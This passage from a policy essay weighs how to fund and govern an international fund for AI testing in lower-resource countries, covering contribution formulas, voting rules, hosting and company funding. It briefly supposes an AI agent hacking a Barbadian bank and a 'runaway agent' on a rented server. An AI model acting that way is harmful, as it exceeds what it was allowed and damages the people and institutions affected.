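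The study's own ratings of the nine funds don't fit this list neatly. It describes the AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria fund as dominated by donors and subject to alleged conflicts of interest, yet AIDS-related deaths in the countries the fund supports fell by 73% between 2002 and 2023. Other programmes and cheaper drugs account for some of that fall, but few people would call the fund a failure. The UN Technology Bank had balanced representation, but it also had vague indicators, irregular payments and too much reliance on voluntary gifts. Fair representation may be worth having for its own sake, but it doesn't seem to make up for unreliable funding. The Technology Bank is also the fund most similar to the proposed Global Fund for AI, so its problems are a reason for concern about that proposal.

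The evidence on donor and company influence is mixed. Velasco and colleagues say that drug companies' seats on Gavi's board helped keep vaccine prices opaque, which is directly relevant to AI. They add that more than 80% of one COVID-19 vaccine's doses went through deals with rich countries in the first year, but this reflects rich governments outbidding others more than it reflects who sat on a board. They also report that 50 donors gave 92% of the money in one round of the AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria fund, but 50 is too many to show that the donor base was concentrated. Their better example is Liberia, where they say indicators chosen by donors displaced the country's own health targets.

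Two of the recommendations need changing for a testing fund. The study proposes giving a country twelve months of funding, followed by a review. A good engineer is unlikely to leave a secure job for a post funded for only one year, so the first grant should last at least three years. The study also leaves staff training and hiring to separate work, although staff are a testing unit's main cost.

### Voluntary or assessed contributions

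With assessed contributions, a formula determines what each government owes. Under the UN's formula, the United States would owe 22% of a $25 million programme, or about $5.5 million a year, and China about 20%, or $5 million. An AI fund that copied the Montreal Protocol's list of payers would not require China to contribute, because the protocol treats it as a developing country. It would be odd for one of the two leading AI powers to receive money from such a fund without paying into it.

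Assessed contributions make it clear which governments have failed to pay, but they can't force a government to pay. Congress, for example, halted American contributions to the Multilateral Fund. Assessed contributions also take longer to negotiate than voluntary ones, since every government will argue about the formula.

An automatic source of income would avoid the need to ask governments for money. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, received 2% of the credits issued under the Clean Development Mechanism. This worked until the carbon market collapsed and the fund had to rely on donations. A share of AI companies' sales would also depend on a market, though AI revenue seems unlikely to vanish soon.

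For a programme this small, voluntary contributions could be enough if donors commit for several years. Ten governments could each give $2.5 million a year, far less than the additional £120 million Britain has promised its own institute. The pledges should be legally binding, like the 10-to-20-year pledges behind Gavi's vaccine bonds. They should also be spread fairly evenly among donors, because if one supplied a quarter of the money and withdrew, ten of the forty countries could lose their testers.

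### Equal or donor-weighted votes

Voting rules matter most when donors disagree with each other. Suppose a fund has 32 recipients and eight donors, who contribute 25%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the money. Under Proposal A, the fund would publish the name of every model that fails a test. All the recipients and the five smallest donors support it. Under Proposal B, the fund would move money from testing to cloud computing supplied by companies in the largest donor countries. The four largest donors and ten recipients support it.

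| Voting rule | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all countries | Passes (37 of 40) | Fails (14 of 40) |
| Majority of votes weighted by contribution | Fails (40%) | Passes (70%) |
| Weighted votes, no donor above 20% | Fails (42%) | Passes (68%) |
| 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | Fails on contributions | Fails on countries |
| Majority of donors and majority of recipients | Passes | Fails |

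*An invented example. One of the donors with a 10% share supports both proposals.*

The Oxford study's 20% cap makes almost no difference here, because it stops a single donor from dominating but not several acting together. The study pairs the cap with a "parity board", which would help if recipients actually held half the seats. The rule that decisions need the support of 60% of countries and of donors providing 60% of contributions comes from the Global Environment Facility. It stops either donors or recipients from forcing a decision alone, but donors with just over 40% of the money can block one.

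Requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients, similar to the Multilateral Fund's rule, would give small donors much more influence. A government paying a quarter of the budget would have one vote among eight donors, the same as one paying a twentieth, and might reasonably refuse to join on those terms. Lower-resource states have less leverage to insist on this rule than India and China had in 1990.

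One possible compromise is for donors and recipients to decide the rules and priorities by separate majorities, while independent experts approve grants. This would give donors some protection against waste, and recipients some protection against a donor that wanted to fund only its allies.

### A new body or a window in an existing one

Governments agreed to create the Green Climate Fund in 2010, and it approved its first projects in 2015. A five-year wait would be very long in AI. A funding window, meaning a reserved pot of money inside an existing fund, could start sooner because that fund already has accountants, auditors and legal agreements with governments.

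Using an existing host would also be cheaper than setting up a new secretariat. A new secretariat with eight staff at $150,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, or about 5% of a $25 million programme, before office and audit costs. A host would charge a fee, but it could share much of this work with its other programmes.

There is no ideal host. The Global Fund for AI doesn't exist yet. The UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund has the weaknesses the advisory body identified in UN funds generally. The World Bank can handle the money, but many recipients would object to a body where voting power depends largely on shareholdings. The international network of AI safety institutes has the expertise but no experience making grants, and Kenya is its only African member.

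A window also has to use its host's procedures, as the CTCN did with UNEP's slow procurement. The host might also spend the testing money on computers, which are easier to buy and publicize. A testing window would therefore need its own technical panel, a written guarantee that the money will be spent on testing, and the right to hire experts quickly. With those conditions, it seems a better start than a new institution, and governments could turn it into a separate fund later if it grew.

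### Money from the companies under test

There is a good case for making AI companies pay for testing, because they have the money and the expertise, and their products create the need for it. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said yes when asked in Bridgetown whether an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

A testing unit may go easy on a company that pays its salaries, even if nobody orders it to. For example, a director who knows that the company will decide on next year's gift in March may delay a critical report until April.

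Many regulators take money from the industries they regulate. Fees from companies cover nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Critics think this has made it too friendly to drug makers, but a company can't cancel its fee because it dislikes a decision, as it could with a voluntary gift. A levy set by law would therefore be better. The countries where the largest developers are based would have to pass that law, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to do so for this purpose.

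If the fund can raise only voluntary gifts, it can at least weaken the link between donor and tester. Companies could pay several years in advance into a common pool, with no say over which countries or products it covers and no vote on the committee. The fund could cap companies' combined gifts at, say, a fifth of its income, and publish every gift. Companies could still offer technical advice, but independent experts would not have to follow it.

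Free computing and model access warrant the same caution. Guterres's report suggests that companies offer services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry that trains its staff on one company's free cloud service may well buy from that company later. A testing unit spends so little on model access that it would usually do better to pay for it.

### Where governments stand

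The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes this position as opposition to every multilateral initiative on governing AI. In 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*.

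A serious argument for this position is that an international body could slow useful technology, and that governments that build no advanced AI would vote on rules that mainly burden others. But a voluntary fund that helps a ministry test a chatbot before buying it doesn't control anyone. The US government might even welcome it, since American officials emphasised adoption at the UN's Geneva meeting in July, and buyers who can test a product may be readier to adopt it. American officials could, however, see a requirement to report incidents to a UN body as the start of global governance. A fund should be able to run without American money but still ask American companies for access to their models.

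China supports the UN's efforts and has nominated a centre for the UN's network, but it is also setting up its own organisation. Critics see that organisation as a bid to lead a rival system. Chinese officials could answer that poorer countries have waited a long time for Western governments to offer something better. Two competing offers may be more useful to a lower-resource state than one, provided it can accept Chinese help and still have access to British tests.

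Other governments want to be able to check the AI models they use. President Emmanuel Macron of France said countries "must build the capacity to audit these models" and not depend on a few private companies. Mottley wants contracts of sale to let a small state cut off a foreign model in an emergency. Such a condition would fit well in purchase contracts that require testing, and it costs donors nothing.

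Recipients' main complaint is that others write the rules. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that civil society groups from developing countries go further, questioning the legitimacy of the whole emerging order and wanting "a South-led AI paradigm". A steering committee with a few seats for "representatives of beneficiaries" is unlikely to satisfy them.

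Aid budgets are shrinking. The OECD reported that aid from its main donor countries fell by about 7% in 2024, after inflation, and expected a further drop of 9% to 17% in 2025. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Any new AI fund that draws on these budgets will compete for money with vaccine and food programs, which a health minister in a poor country might well consider more urgent.

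Donors may do better to pay for at least part of this work from the budgets of their own AI institutes or cybersecurity agencies than from aid budgets. In Britain, those institute and agency budgets are growing. Donors would benefit too if a team in Nairobi could warn them about a faulty model or trace a runaway agent to a rented server.
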